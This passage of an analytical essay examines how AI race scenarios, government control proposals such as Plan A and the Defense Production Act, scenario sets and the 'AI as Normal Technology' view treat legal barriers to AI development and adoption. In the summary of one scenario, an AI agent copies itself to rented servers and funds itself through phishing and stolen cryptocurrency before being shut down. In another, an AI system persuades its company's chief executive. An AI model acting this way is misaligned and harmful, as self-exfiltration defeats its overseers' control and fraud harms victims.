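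They expect officials to use a series of policy levers instead, in combinations that depend on how threatening the situation looks. The levers run from mild to severe:

| What the government wants | Milder levers | More severe levers |
|---|---|---|
| Information about the company | Data on key metrics, customers and incidents | Inspections, early access to models, officials stationed in the company |
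| A say in its management | Advisers, regular consultation with a security panel | A joint management committee, board seats with votes, approval or choice of executives |
| Its research | One-off contracts, joint research | Moving key teams into a federal agency |
| Limits on development | Disclosure of large training runs | Approval before each large run, development licenses, bans above a threshold |
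| Limits on customers | Disclosure of major customers, identity checks | Approval of large contracts, a government agency as sole distributor |
| Limits on uses | Reports on how customers use the models | Licenses for particular uses, bans on dangerous ones |

Some of these have precedents in other industries. Government inspectors work permanently at American nuclear power plants, and in 2008 the government took charge of the boards of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac.

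The strictest government controls on AI development would slow research, and proponents of soft nationalization doubt that the US government would use them unless an international agreement also bound China. They therefore expect the government to take more control over companies' security and customers but to put few limits on how fast companies improve their models. This matches AI 2027, in which security rules tighten while research speeds up.

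Government control of AI development may not always grow. President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to tell the government about very large training runs and share their safety test results. According to *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025), it was the only binding federal rule aimed specifically at frontier AI development, and it never required companies to run any particular test. President Trump revoked the order, one of the mildest measures available to the government, in January 2025.

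Soft nationalization is more probable than The Project partly because it is less specific. Almost any new contract, reporting rule or export control counts as a lever, so it can come true in many ways, whereas The Project requires a merger and an appropriation by a particular date. But this also makes soft nationalization less useful for predicting which lever comes next. The two could also be stages of the same process. AI 2027's slowdown ending begins with contract terms and moves to something a lot like The Project.

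### What the Defense Production Act would allow

Hastings-Woodhouse studied how to make a centralized government project safer, without taking a position on whether one is likely or desirable. In a footnote, she sketches how the president might use the Defense Production Act to create one without literal nationalization. The president would first compel AI companies to accept government contracts for the project, then control who gets computing power so that nobody outside it had enough to train a frontier model, even though doing so would remain legal. She thinks a literal reading of the Act appears to allow this, but notes that whether it is feasible is contested, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

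The Act's wording supports the compulsory contracts well. Section 101 lets the president require any company he finds capable to accept defense orders and fill them first. But it excludes employment contracts, so he could order a company to supply computing but couldn't order a researcher to join the project. Under Commerce Department regulations, a company may also reject an order for something it produces only for its own use and hasn't sold in the past two years, unless the department directs otherwise. A company that kept its best model for internal deployment could try to use this exception.

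Controlling the supply of chips is harder. Section 101 also lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities. But to control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, he must first find that it is scarce, critical and essential to national defense, and that defense needs can't otherwise be met without seriously disrupting that market. AI chips might well pass this test during a race with China. The House bill of April 2026 would also make priority orders harder to justify, since a rival's progress in AI isn't obviously an emergency.

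The Act doesn't provide some other things a centralized project needs. Without the old requisition power, it wouldn't let the government take ownership of a company or its models. It also wouldn't let the president appoint directors, skip environmental review or spend trillions of dollars that Congress hadn't appropriated. It does protect companies from liability for obeying an order, and it gives them a defense against antitrust claims when they cooperate under a government-supervised agreement. That could help the companies in Aschenbrenner's scenario work together, but a permanent merger would go beyond such an agreement.

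Lawyers disagree mostly about how much the broad wording allows. Some think it lets the president allocate facilities to whatever extent he considers necessary, and that judges should be slow to second-guess him on defense. Others think Congress wrote the law for buying tanks and steel, and that a president who wants to reorganize a whole industry needs clearer permission. The Supreme Court has required clear permission from Congress for regulations of vast economic importance, notably in a 2022 climate case, but judges and scholars disagree about whether that requirement applies to national security.

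Both sides can also cite the steel seizure case of 1952, in which the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman had no authority for his takeover of steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. Supporters of a broad reading can argue that Truman did not act under a statute, whereas an allocation order would be issued under one. Opponents can argue that taking all of a company's computing power amounts to a seizure. If a court agreed, the Constitution would require the government to pay fair compensation, which could be enormous for companies of this size.

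The milder measures raise legal doubts too. Biden's reporting rule relied on the Act's power to gather information about industry, and critics complained that he was using a production law to regulate. Trump revoked the order before any court had ruled on the question. A dispute over a centralized project might also never reach a judge, because a company that depends on the federal government for contracts, export licenses and security clearances has good reasons not to sue.

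### Plan A: controls shared with China

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published Plan A, in which the US and China regulate AI development together and delay superintelligence until 2040. Plan A is a recommendation, and the project's *AI 2040* states that the scenario isn't the team's best guess about the future, although it treats what happens after governments adopt the plan as a prediction. The authors individually give Plan A a 3% to 15% chance of happening, according to Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*.

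In the scenario, the US and China reach a deal in 2029, a year before AI research would otherwise have become fully automated. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text but isn't listed as an author, explains in *Introducing Plan A* that the deal has to work even if both countries try to cheat, because neither trusts the other.

The two governments begin with the few companies that design AI chips and the few factories that can make them. They tell these firms to supply only licensed customers, and send inspectors to check. They then look for existing chips. Most are in data centers the size of small cities, which are hard to hide, and the governments trace many of the others through sales records. The team estimates that this would find 98.5% of existing chips. The governments move these chips to licensed data centers, where auditors from the other country can see what the chips are doing.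 Alexander says the monitoring equipment would take a year or two to develop.

OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Alibaba still train and sell models, but under a capability limit that the US and China raise at the same time. The limit stops rising in the mid-2030s, at about the level of the best human experts, and the AIs spend years working out how to make more powerful systems safe. According to ITmedia's *「AIがもたらす破滅の回避には米中合意が必要」 レポートが描く人類とAIの生存戦略*, a Japanese summary of the plan, AI and robots do about 85% of work by 2035 and the economy grows by around 100% a year.

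The plan requires a lot of new law. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, a later essay defending it, lists the main rules. Chip factories, the companies that buy from them, and the data centers that host the chips would have to register with the government and accept inspections. Buyers would need permission to resell. Data centers would need strong protection against cyberattack, and their chips would eventually carry software that lets either the US or China stop them at any time.

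Plan A also uses special economic zones, but for nearly the opposite purpose from AI 2027, where governments create them to waive red tape and build faster than their rivals. In Plan A, all the countries in the deal agree to keep AI-assisted growth inside zones that they monitor together. One reason is that uneven growth could start a new arms race. Alexander points out that if America grew by 150% a year and China by 100%, the American economy would gain about ninefold on the Chinese one in ten years. Another reason is that the technology behind a cancer cure could also produce a weapon. The zones would probably have to relax some rules as well as add monitoring, because doubling an economy every year would be hard under ordinary permitting.

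In Alexander's account, the two governments "simply tell" chip manufacturers whom to supply, but the US government would need legal authority to do this. Export controls mainly cover sales abroad, and the Defense Production Act might cover allocation at home in an emergency, but neither was designed for a decade of registration and foreign inspection of private data centers. Congress would almost certainly have to legislate. *Additional research for Plan A* lists US domestic governance among the subjects that need more work.

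Friedman objects that a scenario meant to stress-test a policy can't assume the political change that the policy depends on. Alexander concedes the assumption, writing that America is wise "by narrative fiat" while its rivals behave realistically. The scenario can still show whether the plan would work once adopted, though Friedman reports that the team itself put the chance of the deal collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years at about 48%. But the scenario can't show that anyone would adopt the plan. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* compares parts of the plan to a fairy tale for the same reason.

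A reader who commented on the AI Futures Project's launch post pointed out that the scenario doesn't consider the government taking over the AI companies, though this would be the simplest option for presidential candidates competing to offer the most dramatic answer to AI. The reader thinks the Defense Production Act and past nationalizations supply the legal authority. That overstates what the Act allows, but the political point is a good one, because a government frightened enough to admit Chinese inspectors might prefer to own the data centers before letting them in.

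### Which rules fall and which appear

In these accounts, pressure to win the AI race removes some rules and adds others, often at the same time. In The Project, power plants go up faster than permits now allow, which data center builders would experience as deregulation. Researchers also accept extreme vetting, constant monitoring and less freedom to leave, and those born in China would probably lose their jobs.

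In these scenarios, whether a rule survives seems to depend on how it affects America's lead over China. Environmental review slows America but not China, so race pressure works against it. Race pressure favors export controls because they hurt China more than America. Security clearances slow hiring but prevent theft, and governments accept the delay because a stolen model could wipe out the whole lead.

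Rules such as medical licensing have little effect on the AI race, so hospitals, patients or AI companies that want them changed could not rely much on fear of China to make their case.

For the same reason, Plan A can include limits on development that The Project can't. A cap on capability that bound only America would help China catch up, while a cap on both countries, verified by inspectors, would leave the gap between them roughly the same. Plan A therefore depends on inspections as much as on caps, and if either side stopped trusting the inspections, the competitive pressure would return.

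### Whether the stories help to cause the race

Critics of race scenarios worry that publishing them makes a race more likely. The officials who decide whether to race can read these scenarios, and if one persuades the US government to start a crash program, the Chinese government has a new reason to start one too.

Whether a story can change a country's decision to race depends on how each side values the possible outcomes. Suppose a country values mutual restraint at 3, racing alone at 2, a race between both at 1, and holding back while its rival races at 0. If p is the chance that the rival holds back, restraint is worth 3p on average and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p, so restraint is better when p is above one half. A story that lowers an official's estimate of p from 60% to 40% therefore changes the best decision from restraint to racing, even though nothing has changed in China.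 But if racing alone is worth 4, racing is better whatever the official believes about the rival, so the story doesn't affect the choice.

Some evidence suggests that Aschenbrenner's essays changed the discussion. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report on how to set up and secure such a project, says people in Silicon Valley had talked about the idea for years and that it reached the mainstream with his essays. Later in 2024, after the essays appeared, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" dedicated to "racing to and acquiring" AGI. This order of events fits the objection but doesn't prove it, since the commission already took a dark view of China and might have made the same recommendation without him.

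Aschenbrenner insists that his main claim is descriptive, but he also draws advice from it. He argues that if a government project is inevitable, it should start early, because officials will need a couple of years to improve security and build a working team. This is reasonable if the project is inevitable, but otherwise the advice could bring about a project that would not have existed. He also assumes that China will probably have launched a formidable effort of its own by then, and an announced American project would make that more likely. He should say how likely the project would be if nobody prepared for it, but he gives no probability.

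The objection is about the effects of a forecast, so it can't show that the forecast is false, since even a self-fulfilling prediction is accurate. If China is going to race regardless, staying silent would also lose the US time it could have spent protecting its models from theft.

Plan A tries to use the same effect to bring about a good outcome. It says that something good can happen if enough people advocate it, and that a detailed story about a workable deal might make each side think the other more likely to keep to one. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group behind it, told Semafor that the aim was careful analysis, not persuasion. But the plan needs both, because a treaty that nobody finds persuasive will never exist.

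In The Project, researchers move to a secure site and work in secret. The Chinese government can't tell whether they are working on defenses or a first strike, and would be wise to assume a first strike. Under Plan A, Chinese auditors could inspect the work.

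## Scenario sets and tabletop exercises with several outcomes

AI 2027, The Project and Plan A each tell one story based on fixed choices about what governments do. A scenario set tells several stories from different starting assumptions, so those decisions vary, and in a tabletop exercise the players make them. The sets show legal barriers falling in ways that the single stories leave out. In one, AI companies threaten to pull out of Europe. In another, employers decide that breaking a rule is worth the risk.

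### Two sets of five futures

The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* sorts its five scenarios by how fast AI progresses and by whether a single dominant actor or many competing ones develop the most advanced systems. The centre used nine yes-or-no factors to generate possible futures, then chose these five partly because they were varied and thought-provoking. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) tells the stories in full and gives each one two endings.

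The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) updates a set of scenarios that the British government made in 2023. For the original, more than 70 experts helped to pick five important uncertainties, such as how capable AI would be and how widely people would use it. Two extreme outcomes for each gave 32 combinations. The team threw out the incoherent ones, which left 13, and experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative. For the update, the office rewrote every scenario, added job losses as a sixth uncertainty and scored each uncertainty from 1 to 5.

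The British scenarios leave out any new policy by the UK government so that officials can test their own policies against them. British law therefore never tightens or loosens in response to events. The scenarios differ in how firms, workers and foreign governments behave. The office declined to estimate how likely each scenario is.

### Governments tighten rules after something goes wrong

In the centre's stories, new restrictions usually follow an accident or an attack. In one ending, *Decentralised Mayhem*, an American company publishes the weights of a powerful model, the numbers anyone needs to run or modify it. Campaigners ask for regulation, but European governments see open models as vital to overstretched public services. In December 2027 a research group breaks the model's safeguards, and ransomware attacks soon hit retailers and city governments. By mid-2028 the US, the EU and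 China have hurriedly passed matching bans on publishing models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

The ban is strict by the story's standards. The largest public models in the story passed 10²⁷ operations in 2026, and the ban covers models trained with a tenth of that computing power. But it was passed after the harm and can't remove copies already online, so it does little about the model that caused the harm.

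The incident in the *Diplomacy* scenario is smaller. An AI agent called Nova copies itself to rented servers and makes about $140,000, mostly from phishing and stolen cryptocurrency, before its developer and the US military shut it down. The US president asks American companies to pause new releases, and governments fund more safety research. Binding limits come more than a year later, when a cautious developer announces that it can't make its newest model safe to release. It asks the US and China to ban all models above a certain capability, including those that companies use only internally.

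The two governments agree to half of this. They stop companies from releasing more capable models and ban open models above 10²⁷ operations, but allow internal development to continue because each fears that the other would overtake it. They leave this gap knowingly, whereas OpenBrain in AI 2027 benefits from a gap that lawmakers overlooked.

In one *Diplomacy* ending, the US, the EU, China and dozens of other countries sign a licensing treaty in late 2031, about four years after the Nova incident. Licensed companies may develop models only up to a capability threshold, which the treaty countries review once a year and can raise by a supermajority. The companies accept audits and on-site inspections and pay a 25% AI tax. The International Atomic Energy Agency enforces the treaty because there is little time to create a new body. Only a few companies get through the bureaucracy, but they are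 enough to serve everyone, so adoption is rapid despite the strict rules on building AI. The world economy ends up growing by 7% a year.

The other ending has no such treaty, and competitive pressure weakens the limit on releases. In July 2031 a developer's chief executive tells the US president that wider use would keep America ahead of China. The president approves a twelve-month pilot for government-chosen research projects, and China copies it within days. Özcan and colleagues make a minor error in describing the president as newly inaugurated, since no regular US inauguration falls between January 2029 and January 2033.

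### Companies and presidents bargain rules away

*Silicon Blackmail* is the clearest case of deregulation in the centre's set, and it has little to do with China. Three American companies control about 85% of the world market for advanced AI. When the EU tries to limit their use of training data in late 2027, the companies warn that they may have to reduce their service or leave. European businesses depend on them by then, and after months of negotiation the EU weakens its proposal in return for small concessions.

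The companies then turn to American states that want audits of AI used in hiring and lending. No state wants to be the only one to lose the services, even if the states together would prefer stronger rules. A federal law would solve that problem, since the companies couldn't move to a friendlier state, but their lobbyists also warn Congress about disruption.

The threat to leave Europe is believable only if customers would suffer more than the companies, which would lose their European revenue. The companies also coordinate their response, and competition law restricts agreements among rivals to withdraw from a market. Özcan and colleagues write that antitrust enforcement is inadequate against companies that run essential infrastructure, but they don't describe a case that fails. Their mechanism is still useful alongside race pressure as an explanation for legal barriers falling, because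 it could work in a country that isn't competing in an AI race.

In the *Take-off* scenario, a company called FrontierAI has an internal AI system by late 2028 that is far beyond anything it has released. The president is worried about how much power this gives the company, so he offers to "remove legal adoption bottlenecks" and provide government contracts if it lets the public use the system. The chief executive resists until the AI system persuades him to agree.

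The president's offer is even vaguer than the special economic zones in AI 2027, since the story doesn't name any bottlenecks. A president could speed up federal purchasing and tell agencies to review their rules. But states license doctors and lawyers, and federal agencies usually have to consult the public before repealing a regulation. He makes the offer shortly before the November 2028 election, so much of the work would fall to the next administration.

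A terrorist group later uses an open model to help make a virus, and several people die. Governments crack down on laboratories and require ultraviolet disinfection in public buildings. The story includes no new restriction on the models, perhaps because nobody could enforce one against copies that have already spread widely.

The *Arms Race* scenario has the most intense rivalry of the five, and its rules mostly get stricter. The US sets up a secret project with three AI companies, investigates their employees and stops European firms from selling chipmaking equipment to China. One ending is war, in which law plays no part. In the other, the US and China agree to pause some military AI, but inspectors can't reliably tell ordinary commercial use from secret training. Governments respond with sweeping restrictions on commercial AI, which damage civilian adoption more than the race did, and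 markets crash.

In the calmer endings, law is part of the background. In *A Bright Winter*, doctors use AI for diagnosis where it is legal. In *The Agent Economy*, AI does 40% of mental work in the US by 2029, and regulations reserve some jobs for humans. None of the ten endings follows a particular licensing or product-approval rule from the first challenge to the final decision.

### Equally capable AI with different legal effects

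The British set covers everyday adoption in more detail. The office assigned the scores in this table on a scale from 1, the low end of what it considers plausible for 2030, to 5, the high end.

| Scenario | Capability | Adoption | Job displacement | Role of law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 1 | 1 | Liability and other legal limits restrict what AI may do alone |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 3 | 3 | Legal limits slow some organizations; Western rules carry little weight over Chinese systems |
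| Augmented Growth | 3 | 4 | 2 | Legal concerns help to keep people involved in most tasks |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 5 | 4 | Firms accept legal risks to keep up with competitors |
| Take-Off | 5 | 4 | 5 | Regulation mostly doesn't hold back adoption |

In the scenarios Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, AI is equally capable and can do most of what a remote worker does. In Augmented Growth, people still check the AI's work and set its direction because of legal, social and practical concerns, and unemployment stays stable. In Transformation Economy, start-ups built around AI take business from slower firms, which then adopt AI despite the legal risks, and unemployment rises to recession levels.

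In Transformation Economy, the Government Office for Science assumes that AI becomes much cheaper than a human worker, so some firms accept the legal risk of adopting it early. Nobody repeals or waives any legal rules. Suppose automating a department saves a firm £10 million but carries what the firm sees as a 20% chance of a £30 million penalty. The expected penalty is £6 million, so a firm that cares only about the average result goes ahead. This reasoning works for fines and lawsuits, but much less well for a doctor who could lose her license or a manager who could go to prison. An insurer might also refuse to cover the firm at all.

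The contrast doesn't prove that law saves jobs, because the authors combined different outcomes for the six uncertainties and then wrote stories to fit them. The two scenarios also differ in other ways, such as computing power, which is scarcer in Augmented Growth and also limits automation there.

Even in Transformation Economy, some legal barriers hold. Planning rules and high energy prices keep Britain from building enough data centers, so it rents computing power from the rest of Europe and the profits go abroad. Some of the new jobs are in areas where regulation prohibits automation, but only half the people who lose their jobs find another.

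Take-Off portrays more capable AI, which beats experts at nearly every mental task from 2029. Clinical trials move at record speed but remain a bottleneck, much as in AI 2027. The US government and the leading companies form a partnership that controls access to the best systems. Close allies get limited access after several months and the public several months after that. As in The Project, this control would be a new barrier, even for a British hospital free to use the systems under British rules.

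All three scenarios with more capable AI score 4 or 5 on adoption. The set therefore has no future in which AI is highly capable but few organizations use it, roughly the future that people who expect slow diffusion predict. The office acknowledges that it generally assumed better AI leads to more use, and that legal, regulatory, organizational and cultural obstacles could prevent this. An official who tests a policy only against these five scenarios would miss that possibility.

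Britain's health department has adapted three of the scenarios to its own field. It assumed that advanced AI would exist and asked how the health and care system would deploy and govern it. It used interviews with clinicians, regulators and others to check whether the results were credible. This is a better way to learn about medical rules than a general scenario, because the people who apply the rules can point out mistakes.

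### A story in which the professions hold out

A single-author story, published online in early 2025 and running to 2040, focuses more on protected professions than either set does. In the story, AI can technically handle remote medical appointments and most legal work by the end of 2025, but laws in many countries protect lawyers by forbidding AI from replacing them. Medical AI goes through regulation during 2026, and only Singapore and Estonia try AI appointments on a significant scale that year. Health systems in Britain, South Korea, China and much of the EU start by using AI for work that patients don't see.

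The protection is weaker for people entering a profession. Employers expect to need fewer junior staff, and not hiring people is much easier than firing them, so new lawyers and analysts struggle to find work. A law that lets only qualified lawyers give legal advice protects those who already have clients, but it doesn't oblige firms to train graduates.

In the story, the law also fails because it is slow. By 2026, amateurs can copy well-known software in weeks. Large technology companies sue them, but the cases will take years, and the copies will have changed the market by then. The US government later tries to keep China from getting tools that prove software correct, but developers of free versions are only about six months behind.

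Some readers argued about the companies' relationship with the state. One assumed that no government had nationalized the AI companies and concluded that they would end up replacing the US government. The author disagreed, arguing that politicians are good at noticing threats to their power and that one government faces several competing companies. These are reasons to expect the state to stay in charge, but they leave open whether it would do so through ownership, the gradual controls of soft nationalization or ordinary law.

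Another reader objected that AI progress seems to slow down mysteriously around 2030. The author replied that AI research continues at unprecedented speed, but that raw intelligence is no longer the bottleneck for almost anything. If so, expensive experiments, physical construction and institutions are the main limits, and a smarter model would do little to get a medical AI approved sooner. The reader expected far more capable AI to find ways around such limits within a few years. They therefore disagree about the professions mostly because they disagree about what superintelligence can do.

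### What players add, and what the rules leave out

*Silicon Blackmail* scripts both the companies' threat and the EU's surrender. In a tabletop exercise, the person playing the European Commission might instead refuse, or propose a deal that nobody else had considered. Exercises also let players feel how hard it is to hold back when another team may be pulling ahead.

Intelligence Rising is a game in which teams play governments and AI companies as the technology advances. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) draws on the observations of facilitators who ran 43 games over four years. They found that races destabilized the simulated world. International agreements came up repeatedly, as did challenges to their robustness, and an unexpected crisis could change the course of a game. These findings are the facilitators' judgments about recurring patterns, and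 they don't establish how often a government would nationalize a company or waive a rule.

RAND, an American research institute, has run exercises in which participants play senior US officials during an AI crisis. This setting favors executive action, because people at an emergency meeting can order an investigation or restrict a company's access to computing, but they can't pass a statute during the meeting, and no judge is present to block their decisions. AI 2027 doesn't report how many legal moves were made in its authors' own exercises.

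Even an exact count of outcomes could mislead. Suppose players nationalized an AI company in 20 of 43 games, or 47%. The usual margin of error would be about 15 percentage points either way, but it would apply only to further games with similar players and the same rules. If the rules let a president nationalize a company by announcing it, the 47% measures how often players want to nationalize one. If only one attempt in five survived Congress and the courts, a company would actually be nationalized in about 9% of cases. The share could be even lower, because a president who expected to lose in court might not try.

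Players also don't bear the consequences of their decisions. Someone who waives environmental review in a game doesn't have to face the neighbors of the new power plant or run for reelection. But people who volunteer for an AI exercise may take the risks more seriously than most officials do, and so may regulate more.

Organizers could measure the effect of legal delay by running two versions of the same game. In one, government orders would take effect at once. In the other, a player acting as the courts could suspend an order for a turn, and spending above a certain amount would need the votes of players representing Congress. If far fewer governments took over AI companies in the second version, the lack of courts and a legislature would explain many of the takeovers in the first.

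## Accounts in which law and institutions slow adoption for decades

None of the British government's five scenarios combines highly capable AI with slow adoption. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think that combination is the most likely future. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, two weeks after AI 2027, they reject a fast takeoff and compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the economy over decades.

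In the essay, Narayanan and Kapoor describe what they consider the median outcome, without probabilities, and argue that people should keep treating AI as a tool under human control. They decline to write a dated story. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they recount that when the AI 2027 team asked them what the world would look like in 2027, they answered that it would look much like 2025. Their account therefore doesn't depend on a long chain of events, but it also makes few predictions about dates or named rules that events could prove wrong.

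### From a better model to a changed workplace

Narayanan and Kapoor divide a technology's path from the laboratory to the economy into stages. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns the methods into products. Diffusion spreads the products through society, and it can require firms to reorganize and legislatures to change the law. In an example from Jotwell, a site where legal scholars review new work, creating the next language model is invention, building a legal research tool on it is innovation, and convincing large numbers of law firms to use the tool is diffusion.

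Faster invention doesn't necessarily bring faster diffusion. Narayanan and Kapoor say their argument would hold even if methods improved arbitrarily fast, because AI's benefits and harms come mainly from its use. For the same reason, they told readers disappointed by OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025 that one weak release was no reason to accept their argument.

In "AI as Normal Technology," Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect the longest delays where mistakes do serious damage. In earlier work they had listed about 50 kinds of software that predict people's behavior to make decisions about them, in fields such as criminal justice, insurance and child protection. Most of these systems still used simple statistical formulas that are decades old, partly because complex models are hard to test. For example, the company Epic sold hospitals a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.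 The tool did well in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in practice. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, a signal that came too late to warn the doctor.

Less dangerous uses also take time because people have to change how they work. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it was used in only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. The study behind these numbers estimated that this raised labor productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, which implies that AI made each of those hours about 25% more productive. Use has surely grown since then, but the number of people who have tried a tool is a poor measure of how much work people do with it.

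Products also have to improve through use, which slows innovation itself. The program AlphaZero taught itself chess in only a few hours because it could play against itself. Self-driving cars have to learn on real roads, where companies can expand tests only as fast as safety allows, and their development has taken more than two decades. Much of what office workers know is unwritten, so AI may have to learn it separately in each organization.

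### How much of the delay comes from law

The table below sorts the limits described in the essay *AI as Normal Technology* and in slides of the same name that Narayanan presented at a World Bank conference. The slides split diffusion into early adoption and later adaptation.

| Stage | Limits other than law | Limits from law |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | Researchers crowd around popular ideas; computing costs money | None named |
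| Innovation | Models are unreliable; products must learn from real use; much knowledge is unwritten | Privacy rules on sharing data, for instance in health care |
| Early adoption | Users have to learn new habits; mistakes can be dangerous | Approval of medical devices; the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk uses |
| Adaptation | Firms have to reorganize work and retrain staff | Older laws that have to change first |

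Where safety is at stake, the law mostly enforces a limit that already exists because AI is unreliable. Even if the Food and Drug Administration had no power over medical devices, a hospital would have good reason to drop a sepsis tool that missed most cases. Others who expect slow adoption also tend to stress technical and organizational problems. In a map of views on AI and work, the Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes a "patient" camp that expects brittle models, false answers and the difficulty of managing change to hold companies back.

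*AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper*, a later article by Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), separates the causes of slow adoption more clearly. Rules against practicing law without a license, and restrictions on which businesses may offer legal services, can keep AI advice from consumers. American litigation is also a contest, so when both sides get a better tool, both may do more work. When documents became digital, lawyers used the larger volume of files to burden their opponents, and costs didn't fall. Finally, judges and lawyers need time to read and decide. These last two causes would remain even if a state repealed its licensing rules.

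How much time a legal change saves depends on whether institutions wait for legal approval before they start adapting. Suppose a hospital needs eight years to reorganize around an AI system and a regulator needs five years to approve it. If both happen at once, abolishing the approval saves nothing, because the hospital still needs eight years. It saves five years if the hospital would otherwise wait for approval before reorganizing. Narayanan and Kapoor don't say which pattern they expect.

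They give law somewhat more weight in the guide. They write that AI is entering a highly regulated world and that the real bottlenecks often resist change because of regulation or other outside constraints. Their example is air traffic control, which still relies on mid-20th-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks. Even so, their forecast that adoption will take decades doesn't depend on legal barriers holding everywhere. If governments waived every rule on AI use tomorrow, unreliable products and slow reorganization would still delay adoption in most industries.

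Law can speed up adoption too. Narayanan and Kapoor say that a US statute passed in 2000 built trust in online commerce by making electronic signatures legally valid. They also note that small drone use grew quickly after federal rules in 2016 clarified what operators had to do. A government that only removed rules could therefore make some firms less willing to adopt AI, because they wouldn't know what they might be liable for.

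### Why they expect regulation to contain races

Narayanan and Kapoor agree that companies race. They list American industries that once competed by cutting safety, including garment factories, meatpacking, steamboats, mining and early aviation. Customers and workers can't easily judge safety, so a company that skimps on it saves money while other people bear the harm. Regulation ends the race by making the company bear the cost, through inspections, liability or labels that inform buyers. Because AI's dangers differ by industry, they want each industry's regulators to handle its own race.

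Narayanan and Kapoor's main evidence is the self-driving industry. Waymo, known for cautious deployment, became the leader in safety and in the market. Cruise expanded more aggressively, lost its license and was due to shut down in 2025. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which was notorious for a lax safety culture. Tesla faced lawsuits and scrutiny from regulators. They think safety caused much of the difference in success. Four companies are too few to establish this, and Waymo also had a rich and patient owner, Google's parent company. But the Cruise case shows that a regulator can force a reckless competitor out of the market.

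They give social media as a case that went worse. TikTok pushed its competitors toward feeds controlled by recommendation algorithms, and regulators reacted slowly. A car crash has a visible victim and usually a traceable cause, but researchers still disagree about how the feeds affect people. By this reasoning, regulators should be better able to contain a race to sell surgical robots than a race to sell AI companions.

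"AI as Normal Technology" finds no straightforward reason for countries to race to lower safety standards. A country that lets its hospitals use unsafe AI mainly harms its own patients, and nuclear power never had an equivalent of the nuclear arms race. The paper accepts that a government in a great-power conflict might tolerate accidents at home to help its AI industry win, but it found no sign of this in 2025. American talk of a race with China was about developing models, and state legislatures had introduced 700 AI-related bills in 2024 alone.

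Narayanan and Kapoor assume that race pressure speeds up invention but mostly leaves the rules on use unchanged. However, they exclude military AI from their analysis, and the waivers in AI 2027 come from an arms buildup. They don't argue that a government would refuse to waive permitting for a robot factory that makes weapons, so the two accounts contradict each other less on this point than they seem to.

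The historical cases also took a long time. The essay dates the safety race in mining from the 19th century into the early 20th. Regulators that slow can contain a race only if AI also spreads slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor recognize this risk and call the speed of adoption a key number to watch, but in 2025 they knew of no consequential task in which AI had been adopted quickly, even without regulatory barriers.

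### What held back electric factories

Their main precedent for slow diffusion is the electrification of factories, which they take from the economic historian Paul David. Nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central generating station, electricity had still done little for productivity.

In a steam-powered factory, one engine drove all the machines through shafts and belts, so the machines had to stand where the shafts ran. Owners gained little by replacing the engine with a large electric motor and keeping everything else the same. The big gains came when they gave machines their own motors and arranged them along the flow of production. This required new buildings, new ways of controlling the process, workers with more autonomy, and different hiring and training. Owners could only learn what worked by experimenting.

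Law hardly appears in the history of electrification. A factory owner could usually buy a motor without a regulator's approval, but still gained little from it. In his slides, Narayanan classes electrification under changes to organizations and business models, and adds that "in other cases" diffusion requires changes to institutions, laws and norms. The precedent supports a delay of decades but provides almost no evidence about whether legal barriers hold. The delay came mainly from the need to redesign workplaces and train staff, so AI that could do both quickly would remove its main cause.

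*AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), a critique posted online, rejects the comparison with electricity, arguing that earlier technologies complemented human thinking, whereas AI emulates it. It instead compares the speed of AI adoption with that of social media, search engines and smartphones, which took off in years. These are a better match for how people get access to AI, since a chatbot needs no new building. But factory electrification may still be the closer comparison for a bank or hospital that has to reorganize its work.

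### What held back self-driving cars

To help separate the effects of law from those of technology, one can ask whether the cars would have spread much sooner without legal restrictions, and whether excellent cars would have spread under the laws that existed.

For most of the past two decades, the law probably wasn't what held back self-driving cars. The British magazine Prospect attributes the delay to the many unusual situations that arise on the road. IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* adds that human error has moved from driving to coding, where it is harder to find. Companies need extensive testing on real roads to reduce it, according to the article. Abolishing permits wouldn't have removed either problem. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves describe regulation's role in the industry as small but helpful.

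American states offer a rough test of the second question because their rules differ. Arizona and Texas let companies operate driverless cars early on with few approvals. California requires permits from two agencies, one for driving without a human and another for carrying paying passengers. New York has required a human behind the wheel. Phoenix, in Arizona, got a driverless taxi service for the general public in 2020, about three years before California allowed Waymo to charge for driverless rides at all hours across San Francisco. But by November 2025, about two-thirds of Waymo's roughly 2,500 cars were in California and less than a tenth were in Texas, while New York City had no driverless service.

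Permissive rules seem to have given Arizona a head start, but they gave Texas no lasting lead over California, which has large, rich cities and much of the industry. The comparison is loose because Waymo also chose cities for their weather and customers. Still, it suggests that requiring a permit delays a good system somewhat, while a rule that no driverless system can satisfy keeps it out for as long as the rule lasts.

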